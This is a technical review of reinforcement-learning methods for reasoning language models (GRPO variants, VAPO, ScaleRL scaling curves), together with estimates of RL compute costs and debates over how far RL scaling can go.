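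The Qwen team had previously kept GRPO stable with Routing Replay, which records which experts handled each rollout and forces the model to use the same ones during the update. This takes extra memory and communication, and GSPO makes it unnecessary. In the published comparison, the GRPO run had Routing Replay and carefully tuned clipping limits, so it was a stronger baseline than the DAPO team's first run. But the paper shows the results only as curves for a single model, and it comes from the company that used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

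Other researchers question using one ratio per response. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) points out that a few extreme tokens can still dominate that ratio. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) averages the same way but keeps a separate ratio for each token, and reports steadier updates and higher entropy than GRPO on mixture-of-experts models. *HISPO* (2026) argues that GSPO cannot distinguish one part of a long chain of thought from another. GSPO also gives each response equal weight whatever its length, which brings back the division by length that Liu and colleagues had removed.

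MiniMax's CISPO keeps every token, while the Qwen team's GSPO discards whole responses, yet each team reports a clear improvement over GRPO. The most likely explanation is that PPO's token-by-token clipping suited long reasoning so badly that quite different replacements could beat it.

### The case for keeping the value model

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a model reasons correctly for 9,000 tokens and then makes a mistake in the last line, the update lowers the probability of the correct steps along with the wrong one. A value model could in principle locate the mistake, because its prediction should fall at that point.

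Another ByteDance paper, *VAPO* (2025), makes this argument and tries to fix PPO instead of replacing it. Ordinary PPO on Qwen2.5-32B scored only 5% on AIME 2024. The paper identifies two faults in how PPO trains the value model. The first is that the value model usually starts as a copy of the reward model, which was trained to score finished responses and gives misleading predictions for unfinished ones. The second is how PPO spreads the final reward back over earlier tokens. It multiplies the reward's influence by a factor λ, usually 0.95, at each step back. A hundred tokens before the end, that influence is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so in a long chain of thought the value model learns almost entirely from its own earlier predictions.

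VAPO first trains the value model alone on rollouts from a fixed policy, and it sets λ to 1 in the value model's own training so that the reward does not fade. For the policy, λ depends on the length of the response:

λ = 1 − 1 / (α × length)

If α is 0.05, for example, λ is 0.95 for a response of 400 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The reward keeps 82% of its influence 100 tokens before the end of the longer response.

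VAPO reached 60.4% within 5,000 steps, about ten points above DAPO, and the team reports that no run crashed. The gain can't all be credited to the value model, because VAPO also uses DAPO's clipping limits and token weights, samples in groups as GRPO does, and adds a term that trains the policy directly on its correct rollouts. Comparing the two methods by number of steps also favors VAPO, which needs more computation per step because it trains two networks. Still, the result shows that value models had failed on long reasoning because of fixable faults, and laboratories may have abandoned them for GRPO too early.

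### Asynchronous training

In the simplest set-up, a training step cannot finish until the last rollout is complete. Some rollouts are many times longer than others, and much of the hardware sits idle until they finish. According to *MiniMax-M1*, rollout time is often the main bottleneck.

Asynchronous training avoids the wait by having one group of machines generate rollouts continuously while another updates the parameters. The generating machines periodically receive a new copy of the model. Some systems also interrupt a long rollout and finish it later with a newer version of the model. This keeps the hardware busy, but the rollouts come from a policy several updates out of date. Their ratios are further from 1, so weaknesses in the clipping and the ratios matter more.

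Ghosh and colleagues try to work out how much delay training can tolerate. In their model, the average reward behaves like a weight on a damped spring, and outdated rollouts reduce the damping. Training becomes unstable when

K × learning rate × updates between refreshes > 1 − momentum

K is the stiffness of the spring, and momentum is the share of the previous update that carries over into the next one. At the usual momentum of 0.9, the right-hand side is only 0.1. Near this threshold, a laboratory that refreshes its generating machines half as often has to halve the learning rate. Ghosh and colleagues confirmed the threshold in a small artificial problem that meets their assumptions exactly, but their runs with language models were too far from it to test it.

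Small rounding differences can also disrupt training. Laboratories generate text with one program and train with another, and the two can give the same token different probabilities even when the parameters are identical. At MiniMax, the correlation between the two sets of probabilities was about 0.9, low enough to stop the reward from rising. Engineers traced the error to very large values in the output layer, and computing that layer with 32-bit precision raised the correlation to about 0.99. The problem had not appeared in smaller models of a more conventional design. Zheng and colleagues normally recompute every probability with the training program, but they expect that GSPO could make this step unnecessary, because rounding errors have less effect on a ratio that covers a whole response.

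The methods of 2025 were still in use in 2026. Ghosh and colleagues call GRPO "a standard tool". *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which describes training AI agents to review scientific papers and answer reviewers, chose GSPO, citing GRPO's frequent instability on large mixture-of-experts models. Newer proposals, including *HISPO* and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), still focus on the ratio and the clipping, the parts that the 2025 papers had changed.

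### What the repairs were worth

The main fixes appeared between March and July 2025, within about six months of R1. Several change only a few lines of code, and Liu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter run took 216 GPU-hours, which a university group can afford. Three teams corrected the same division by length in the same month, which also suggests that the idea was easy to find for anyone who looked closely at the formula.

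The reported gains look larger than they were because they were often measured against weak baselines. DAPO beat basic GRPO by 20 points, but it beat DeepSeek's recipe by only 3, less than one problem on a 30-problem exam. The DAPO team suspected that DeepSeek had left important details out of its paper. If so, most of the 20 points came from rediscovering what DeepSeek already knew, and an analyst who measures progress from public papers would count the same advance twice.

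The gains in speed are more impressive. DAPO used half as many training steps as DeepSeek had on the same base model, and CISPO then matched DAPO with half of DAPO's steps. Together, these results imply that the number of steps needed fell by about three-quarters between January and June 2025. The reduction in compute is uncertain, because the teams may have used different batch sizes and DAPO's step count excludes the rollouts it discards. Even a smaller reduction would be very fast progress for five months, but that pace is unlikely to continue once the obvious faults in the algorithms are fixed.

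Nearly all of this evidence also comes from Qwen models and mathematics problems, and each method's favourable results come from the team that developed it. To rank the methods properly, one team has to run them all on the same model with the same budget, as researchers have since done at larger scale.

None of the repairs can explain the first jump, however, because DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero before any of them appeared in print.

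## How performance rises and levels off within a training run

In October 2025, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) provided the comparison that the algorithm papers of early 2025 lacked. The team, from Meta and several universities, ran the competing methods on one model and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in all. They wanted to know whether the early part of a run predicts its final performance, as it does in pre-training. For stable recipes, the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve that flattened out, and the team could predict the later part from the earlier part.

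### The curve

The law relates the pass rate R on held-out problems to the reinforcement learning compute C:

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning starts. A is the asymptote, the pass rate that the recipe approaches as compute grows without limit, so A − R₀ is the total possible gain. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of that gain. B sets the steepness of the curve, with a higher B meaning that the pass rate rises over a narrower range of compute.

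If B is 1, a run has made 9% of its total gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 91% at ten times C_mid, and 99% at a hundred times C_mid. The first two of these tenfold increases each add 41% of the total, the third adds 8%, and a fourth would add less than 1%. Someone who had seen only the first two would have little warning that the gains were about to shrink.

Most of the fitted curves are steeper than the curve with B at 1, where a run needs 81 times as much compute to get from 10% to 90% of its gain. In the team's standard run, B was 1.92, which reduces the factor to about 10. The shape also depends on the subject. When the team trained one model on mathematics and code together, getting from 10% to 90% of the gain took a ninefold increase in compute for mathematics and a 56-fold increase for code.

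The law does not describe the start of training, which Khatri and colleagues normally leave out of their fits. For roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems, the pass rate rises quickly and almost in proportion to compute. Their curve is therefore good evidence about how performance levels off but weak evidence about how much the earliest training improves it.

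### The experiments

The team started with an 8-billion-parameter model that it had fine-tuned on worked examples of reasoning. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning on a public set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, using 48 problems and 16 rollouts per problem in each step. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each of 1,000 held-out problems 16 times.

First, the team changed one feature of a GRPO-like baseline at a time, in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. It combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, which contains no new method, and then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally, it trained with larger batches, longer answers and a larger model, including one run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Three identical ScaleRL runs gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015, so the team treats differences in ceiling below 0.02 as noise.

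### What moves the ceiling

In the short runs, MiniMax's switch to 32-bit precision in the output layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The choice of loss, the formula that turns rewards into updates, also affected the ceiling, which was much higher with MiniMax's CISPO and the Qwen team's GSPO than with DAPO. Loosening DAPO's upper clipping limit first raised its ceiling and then lowered it.

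Other refinements that researchers had argued over made little difference. GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, performed about the same as Dr. GRPO, which omits that step, and a third variant. Continuous asynchronous training mainly helped the model reach a similar ceiling sooner.

The 16,000-GPU-hour runs make the precision result harder to interpret. When the team removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, every version reached about the same ceiling. Returning to lower precision hardly mattered for the 8-billion-parameter model, and returning to DAPO's loss mainly made training less efficient (B fell from 2.01 to 1.77). The jump from 0.52 to 0.61 therefore shows how much the precision fix helped a fragile recipe. That baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours because too many rollouts hit the length limit, so nobody could have trained it long enough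 to see its ceiling. A low ceiling (A) may reflect a fault in the recipe more than the limits of reinforcement learning.

Khatri and colleagues also independently tested the rival replacements for PPO's clipping. CISPO worked about equally well over a wide range of settings. GSPO was nearly as good when it ran smoothly, but several runs collapsed midway. On Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta, restarting from an earlier checkpoint did not fix the problem. The Qwen team had presented GSPO as the stable choice for mixture-of-experts models. Khatri and colleagues looked for a bug in their own code and found none, but the disagreement shows that a result from one laboratory's software may not hold in another's.

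Larger changes to the set-up raised the ceiling even with the full recipe in place:

| ScaleRL run | Ceiling A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard settings | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| 2,048 rollouts per step instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

A method can perform worse early in a run but better later, as the larger batch did. According to the fitted curves, the standard run had made 79% of its total gain after 5,000 GPU-hours, while the large-batch run had made 21%. A laboratory that compared them at that point would have picked the one with the lower ceiling. The larger model, Scout, raised the ceiling most, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

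### How far ahead the curve predicts

For the 100,000-hour run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and found that it closely matched the rest. This test was not very demanding because, according to the fitted curve, the run had made 93% of its total gain by the halfway point and 98% by the end. Since the total gain cannot be more than 64.5 percentage points, the second half added about 3 points at most. A forecast of no change would have been nearly as accurate. The test on Scout was harder, because the team used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict performance up to 45,000, but that run had also made 90% of its gain by the end of the fitted period.

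The type of curve matters more than these tests suggest. Studies of pre-training usually fit a power law, in which the gap to the ceiling shrinks by the same factor with each doubling of compute. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the long run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours and got a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 from both starting points, and the run did level off near there. The S-shaped curve was clearly the better choice, but the team could check this only because it had completed the run.

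A straight line on a logarithmic axis is the main alternative. Close to the midpoint, the S-shaped curve is almost straight:

share of total gain ≈ 1/2 + (B / 4) × ln(C / C_mid)

With B at 1, the line gives 67.3% at twice C_mid, where the true value is 66.7%, but 108% at ten times C_mid, where the true value is 91%. So a run that covers only the middle of the curve cannot show whether a ceiling lies ahead. Such a run would produce nearly straight charts like OpenAI's for o1.

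Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested both shapes on two GRPO training runs of Qwen3-14B-Base, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and one with 5,000 coding problems added. They fitted each shape to the first 200 steps, where the two were often nearly indistinguishable, and then continued training to step 350, at almost twice the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run's later scores fell below it by a growing margin.

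Predictions for mathematics held up over that doubling, but those for coding and planning were much less reliable. Cheng and colleagues tested the model on separate benchmarks, some in subjects it had not trained on. This was a harder test than the ScaleRL study's, which took its validation problems from the same collection as its training problems.

Their results also show how unreliable a fitted ceiling can be. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the ceiling is 48.5% if they measure compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% if they measure it in training steps. The model had already scored 36.7% at step 200, so the remaining gain would be about 12 points by the first estimate and about 1 by the second. For the mathematics run on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best fit put the ceiling at 100%, the highest value allowed. Cheng and colleagues warn that such values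 "do not establish long-run performance ceilings".

A straight line cannot continue forever either. For the mixed run on AIME 2024, the fitted line rises about 22 points for each tenfold increase in compute. From 46% at step 200, it would pass 100% after about two and a half more tenfold increases. A straight line is still useful for describing a limited range, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses it that way. Most of the chess runs in that paper stopped well before the curve flattened, so it estimates the slope and does not try to find a ceiling.

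Evidence from a frontier developer is thinner. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports log-linear growth in the model's success on its training problems, both for single attempts and for the best of 16, along with smooth gains on held-out tasks. Meta measures compute in training steps, but a step can take more compute as training goes on because rollouts can grow longer. The log-linear trend also covers only the training problems, where success can keep rising after scores on other problems have stopped improving. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model went through the same mathematics problems 20 times. After the fifth pass, its success on them rose from 69% to 77%, while its score on a separate test stayed at about 72%. Meta's held-out results suggest that Muse Spark had not reached that stage, but they come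 from an announcement promoting the model and the company's plans for larger ones.

Part of the levelling off comes from how researchers measure performance. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so it must eventually flatten, even if the model would still be improving on harder problems. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning outside language models, instead uses an Elo rating, a score used to rank chess players that has no maximum. The rating rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the paper reports reliable extrapolation over a hundredfold increase in compute. The limit on pass rates cannot fully explain the ScaleRL ceilings, though, because they lie between 0.6 and 0.7, far below the maximum of 1.

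### Why a run levels off

The spring model of GRPO by Ghosh and colleagues offers one explanation. In a simple case, it gives the average reward after t steps as

share of total gain = 1 − (1 + ωt) × e^(−ωt)

where ω depends on settings such as the learning rate and momentum. The reward starts slowly, rises fastest at t = 1/ω, when the run has made 26% of its gain, and then levels off. At 5/ω it has made 96%, and at 10/ω more than 99.9%. This is a much more abrupt end than in the ScaleRL law, where doubling the compute late in a run removes about three-quarters of the remaining gap.

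The formula fit the training reward well in runs with three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters (R² of at least 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit). But the runs were short and used grade-school problems, and the formula often fit held-out scores less well. In the formula, the force that pulls the reward toward its plateau is proportional to the weight of the KL penalty. ScaleRL runs have no such penalty and still level off, so something else must set their ceiling.

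A likely cause of the plateau is that the run uses up its useful problems. As training goes on, the model reliably solves more of the problems, while others remain too hard for its size and the limit on answer length. The model learns nothing from either kind under GRPO-style training. This would explain why longer answers and a larger model both raise the level at which performance plateaus, since either would let the model solve some of the hardest problems.

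The number of attempts per problem can matter for the same reason. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with 16 attempts per problem. Further training with 16 attempts left its mathematics performance flat and then made it worse, but training with 512 raised it again, so the plateau came from the training recipe rather than the model's limit. More attempts are more likely to include a rare success that training can reinforce. Khatri and colleagues found almost no effect when they varied the number from 8 to 32 with the total batch size fixed, but that range may have been too narrow to show one.

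### From one run to a whole field

Khatri and colleagues state that their law holds for a fixed model and fixed training data. But from one release to the next, laboratories may change the base model, the training problems, the length of answers and the training recipe, and any of these changes can start a new curve with a higher ceiling. Progress across a company's models can therefore look steady even if every run levels off, so a run that levels off is poor evidence that the field is about to slow down.

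On the standard ScaleRL curve, a run at ten times C_mid has made almost 99% of its total gain, so another tenfold increase in compute would add only about 1% of that gain. If scores keep rising through several tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute, the extra compute is therefore unlikely to be the only cause. Better base models, new problems and better training recipes probably contribute too.

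Those changes often increase the compute the next run needs to approach its ceiling. With longer answers or a larger batch, the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling rose by 3.5 points, but the model needed more than four times as much compute to get halfway to it.

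## The growth of reinforcement learning compute and the price of the next tenfold

Reaching a higher performance ceiling usually takes more compute, so the pace of progress depends partly on how fast laboratories can raise their spending on reinforcement learning. Raising it stops being cheap once they spend about as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. Few companies publish figures that show how close they are to that point.

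### What DeepSeek spent on R1

DeepSeek's first paper on R1 did not give the compute for reinforcement learning, so Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimated it from the description of the method:

compute = steps × questions per step × rollouts per question × tokens per rollout × active parameters × FLOP per parameter per token

Epoch AI estimated from charts in the paper that training ran for about 8,000 steps, with an average of 4,000 tokens per rollout. It used 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of the usual 6, because generating long texts takes more compute with DeepSeek's network design. The paper did not state the batch size, which Epoch AI named as the main uncertainty, so it assumed 1,024 questions and 64 rollouts per question, as in DeepSeek's earlier work. The resulting estimate was 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20% of the pre-training compute, at a cost of roughly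 $1 million.

That estimate now looks far too high. DeepSeek disclosed in its revised paper that R1-Zero used 512 rollouts per step, 128 times fewer than Epoch AI assumed. With the other figures unchanged, the total falls to about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 0.2% of pre-training. The hardware record also rules out the higher figure. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero trained on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Running nonstop at the speed Epoch AI assumed, those chips could have performed at most 5.5 × 10²³ operations.

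Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of pre-training compute. This is a ratio of GPU-hours, about 100,000 for reinforcement learning to the 2.66 million that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists for pre-training. GPU-hours include the time that reserved chips sit idle, as they do in reinforcement learning while the longest rollouts finish. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning therefore took about 4% as much GPU time and money as pre-training, but perhaps only 0.2% as much arithmetic.

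Other developers see a smaller gap of the same kind. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting existing models, estimates hardware use at 85% during continued pre-training but 35% and 56% in its two reinforcement learning stages, with wide margins of error. The team also reserved 32 extra GPUs throughout those stages for a language model that graded the answers.

Training the finished R1 took another 80 hours on the same 512 chips, and creating its fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU-hours. The total of 147,000 GPU-hours is 5.5% of the GPU-hours used for pre-training. At $2 per GPU-hour, it costs about $300,000, less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate. Neither figure includes failed runs, experiments or salaries.

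### Other open models

Nvidia used about as many GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron Ultra as DeepSeek did for R1, according to Epoch AI, and the two models scored about equally well. Yet this was under 1% of Llama-Nemotron Ultra's pre-training compute, because its base model, Llama 3.1 405B, had used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about thirteen times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning also scored well after only 90 steps of reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI puts at under 0.01% of pre-training compute. Both companies had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by other models, R1 in Nvidia's case and OpenAI's o3-mini in Microsoft's. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how much reinforcement learning a company did itself.

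Several open projects have since published their own figures. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the cost of training its 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, which implies about 1.4 million GPU-hours at the stated $2 an hour. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning for the later version, Olmo 3.1 Think, ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs. *EngGPT2* (2026) and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which covers a model for Indian languages, both break down GPU-hours by training stage. The chips differ, so each stage's share of the total is easier to compare than its hours.

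| Model | Stage counted | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 101,000 | 3.8% of pre-training hours |
| R1, including R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning data | 147,000 | 5.5% of pre-training hours |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Reinforcement learning | 140,000 | Under 1% of pre-training FLOP |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Reinforcement learning | 134,000 | About 10% of Olmo 3's total hours |
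| EngGPT2 | All post-training | 4,000 | 1.7% of pre-training hours, 0.7% of FLOP |
| Indic model | Final reinforcement learning run | 763 | 2.2% of continued pre-training hours |

The last figure leaves out discarded runs and the pre-training of the model that the team adapted. Discarded runs can be expensive. The Olmo team, for example, ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings.

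DeepSeek may have gone further than any of these. An unsigned comparison page, *DeepSeek V4*, puts post-training for DeepSeek-V3.2 at more than 10% of the cost of pre-training, but lists the share for V4, the 2026 model, as unspecified. According to *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence*, DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on more than 32 trillion tokens, over twice as many as V3. Even if post-training stayed at the same percentage of pre-training cost, DeepSeek could therefore do much more reinforcement learning than before.

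### The leading companies

For the leading closed models of 2026, no comparable figures appear to be public. The evidence from 2025 consists mostly of launch charts.

One of OpenAI's charts shows o3, which came about four months after o1, with ten times as much training compute. The presenters did not explain what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI infers that it covers reinforcement learning alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scores about 25% on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If that were all the compute used to train it, the model could hardly have solved any of the problems.

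xAI's launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, included a chart with pre-training in white and reinforcement learning in orange. Ord reads it as suggesting that the two had become about equal. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million, so an even split would mean about $250 million for reinforcement learning. Amodei had predicted spending of hundreds of millions only six months earlier. But the chart was promotional, and if it measures GPU-hours, the share by FLOP could be well below half.

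The share can also rise because pre-training shrinks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates this with round numbers. If reasoning training is worth a tenfold increase in pre-training, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can get the same performance by cutting pre-training to $20 million and keeping post-training at $2 million. Post-training then rises from 1% to 10% of pre-training spending.

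Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model for GPT-5 and scaled up its post-training as far as data, time and experiments allowed. A larger model would have been slower and more expensive to train on practice tasks, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. This account covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on all research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5.

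### The catch-up arithmetic

If a company spends R times as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies its training bill by

(1 + 10R) / (1 + R)

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, and with pre-training held constant, a company would have to wait this long for the budget to cover each tenfold increase:

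| Reinforcement learning relative to pre-training | Training bill multiplied by | Months of budget growth |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09 | Under 1 |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8 | 5 |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 | 15 |
| Any later tenfold increase | Nearly 10 | About 20 |

Together, the first two increases take less than half a year of budget growth, and the third takes more than a year. Companies also have to build tasks and fix their training programs, so even the first two increases took months in practice. If a company increases pre-training and reinforcement learning compute at the same rate, a tenfold increase in each takes about 20 months.

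In May 2025, Epoch AI used this reasoning to forecast when the fast phase would end. It took R1's 6 × 10²³ FLOP as a rough guide to the first reasoning models and put the largest training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, about 160 times as much. If reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold every four months, it would grow a thousandfold in a year while the largest runs grew fourfold, and would catch up in about 11 months. If the tenfold increase took three or five months instead, catching up would take 8 or 15 months. Epoch AI therefore expected reinforcement learning to catch up by 2026. After that, its compute could grow only about as fast as total training compute, and progress in reasoning models might slow as well.

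The forecast used a compute estimate for R1 that was probably about a hundred times too high, but the error matters little. Starting from 5 × 10²¹ FLOP adds less than a year to the forecast, because at the assumed growth rate compute increases a hundredfold in about eight months. The assumption that a single jump, from o1 to o3, represented a trend is more doubtful.

If xAI's chart is accurate, one company reached parity sooner than Epoch AI had forecast. In September 2025, Epoch AI wrote that the growth could not continue for much more than a year. In November, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity but were probably close. These estimates don't show when progress will slow, since new methods and better data could make up for slower growth in compute.

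It is also unclear whether companies should go beyond parity. In the small models of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the best share for reinforcement learning grew with the total budget. In the simplified mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), by contrast, pre-training should always get the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning rises at first and then falls. If that holds for large language models, companies would do best to stop short of parity, and the catch-up would end even sooner.

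### Ord's exchange rates

Ord tried to estimate how much another tenfold increase in compute would improve performance, starting from OpenAI's two o1 charts, each of which covers a hundredfold range of compute. Accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, or 30 points per tenfold increase, and from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning, or 16 to 17 points per tenfold increase.

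The later chart of o1 and o3 has a similar slope. Accuracy rises from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grows 10,000-fold, or 15 to 16 points for each tenfold increase. Ord concludes that matching a given gain from inference compute takes twice as many tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute. Ten times as much reinforcement learning compute would therefore improve accuracy by the same amount as about three times (√10) as much inference compute.

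To compare this with pre-training, he takes the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which used about 100 times as much pre-training compute. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that 100 times as much training is worth about 1,000 times as much inference. Ord's rule then gives

1,000² = 1,000,000

times as much reinforcement learning for one GPT-sized step.

Ord estimates that companies have already increased reinforcement learning compute about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training cost. Another increase of that size would multiply the cost by about a million. He calculates that for Grok 4, xAI would have to replace each of its 200,000 GPUs with five data centres the size of the existing one and use five years of the world's electricity. In the October 2025 version of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase,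 and the November version allows for one or two.

The evidence for this argument is limited. The slopes come from a few points on OpenAI's charts, all for versions of AIME. Ord argues that other companies can't be doing much better, since their models are about as good as OpenAI's, but he has no training curves from them. He also notes that o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score, as his rule predicts, and that GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3. The GPT-5 comparison is a weak test because OpenAI has not said how much reinforcement learning the model received, and a better base model could also have reduced token use.

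The 100% limit on AIME scores barely changes the ratio between the two slopes. On the o1 charts, the slope for reinforcement learning is still about half the slope for inference when scores are converted to log-odds, a scale with no maximum. The limit matters more for the extrapolation. No test can show whether a straight line through the middle of AIME's range continues for another factor of a million in compute, and single training runs with a fixed recipe flatten long before that.

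Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that there is too little data for strong conclusions and that better algorithms can make the slope steeper. It cites Khatri and colleagues' ScaleRL recipe, whose curve rises more than twice as steeply as that of ordinary GRPO, though at much lower compute. It adds that OpenAI had little reason to save reinforcement learning compute while it was a small part of the total cost, and that better and more varied tasks have probably raised the returns since then.

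Ord's final figure is very sensitive to the slope because the slope enters as an exponent. Doubling it would reduce the requirement for a GPT-sized step from 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning to 1,000 times. Starting from parity, with total compute growing fourfold a year, the millionfold increase would take more than nine years and the thousandfold increase about four and a half.

If OpenAI improved its algorithms or tasks between o1 and o3, some of the gain that Ord attributes to compute came from those improvements, and extra compute alone contributed even less than he estimates. The old charts therefore support a modest return to compute, but they don't measure how much a laboratory gains when it improves compute, tasks and algorithms together.

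Another objection comes from a commenter on *How well does RL scale*, a forum copy of the essay, who argues that Ord compares the two kinds of compute only where both work. According to the commenter, reinforcement learning also raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping, so a model without it could not catch up by thinking 100 times as long. Ord agrees that reinforcement learning makes longer chains of thought useful and regards this as its main benefit, but he argues that the company then has to pay for the longer chains every time someone uses the model. The exchange rate is best read as comparing two ways of improving a model that can already reason.

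### Information per unit of compute

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord offers a theoretical reason for the poor returns. In pre-training, the model learns from every token. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most about 16 bits of information, but a partly trained model can already guess much of the text, so Ord estimates that it gains about 3 bits per token.

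A rollout scored only as right or wrong conveys at most one bit, however long it is. It conveys the full bit when the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.29 bits when the success rate is 5%. For a rollout of 10,000 tokens, the maximum is 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pre-training. Long software tasks can take a million tokens, which makes the maximum per token 3 million times less than in pre-training.

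These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord gives several reasons for caution. A model may not absorb all the information in ordinary text, and much of that text is unhelpful, whereas the success or failure of an attempt is nearly always relevant to the task. Developers can also give partial credit, which conveys more than one bit.

The number of bits in a training signal is a poor measure of its benefit, as R1-Zero shows. Its reinforcement learning used 512 rollouts in each of about 8,000 steps, so the correctness scores contained at most 4 million bits. Pre-training supplied about 44 trillion bits, at 3 bits per token. Training on the correctness scores still more than quadrupled the model's AIME score.

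Ord argues that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in depth, while pre-training teaches a little about almost everything. He expects reinforcement learning's low information rate to result in fewer new abilities in subjects that the developers did not train for.

The argument also does not directly explain the slopes on OpenAI's charts. As a commenter on the forum copy points out, a constant handicap, even a factor of 10,000, moves a curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without making it flatter. To flatten the curve, the handicap would have to grow during training, which could happen if rollouts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. A score that rises with the logarithm of the number of steps would then rise half as steeply against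 the logarithm of compute as it would with rollouts of constant length. A laboratory could avoid part of this loss by capping rollout length.

### The cost of longer thinking

A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it pays for inference on every answer. Ord notes that the leading companies already spend more on running their models than on training them. If most future gains require longer thinking, those gains will also make each answer more expensive.

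Epoch AI agrees that extra inference is often better value than extra reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already solve. But it disputes that inference will stay expensive, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. Costs fall as developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely, and run them on better chips with more efficient software. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that small imitation models tend to be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, so the measured fall in cost may overstate the real one.

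*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen very fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models. Ord and Epoch AI can both cite this result, since Ord is concerned with the cost of the best available performance and Epoch AI with the cost of matching last year's. In *Is a compute crunch coming*, Epoch AI expects that, if current trends continue, access to the best models will become more expensive while cheaper models quickly catch up.

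In the forum discussion, which does not address Epoch AI's reply, Ord argues that customers' budgets limit how far inference can grow. Many people pay about $1 a day for a subscription. By his estimate, a GPT-sized step through inference alone needs 1,000 times as much compute per query, and few people could pay $1,000 a day. He thinks most consumers might accept paying ten times as much, at most. After that, inference could grow only as fast as efficiency improves, which he puts at about threefold a year. A commenter replies that customers will pay more for models that can do longer tasks, because those models are worth more. Ord accepts that this may be true for some business uses, such as programming, but doubts that it is widely true.

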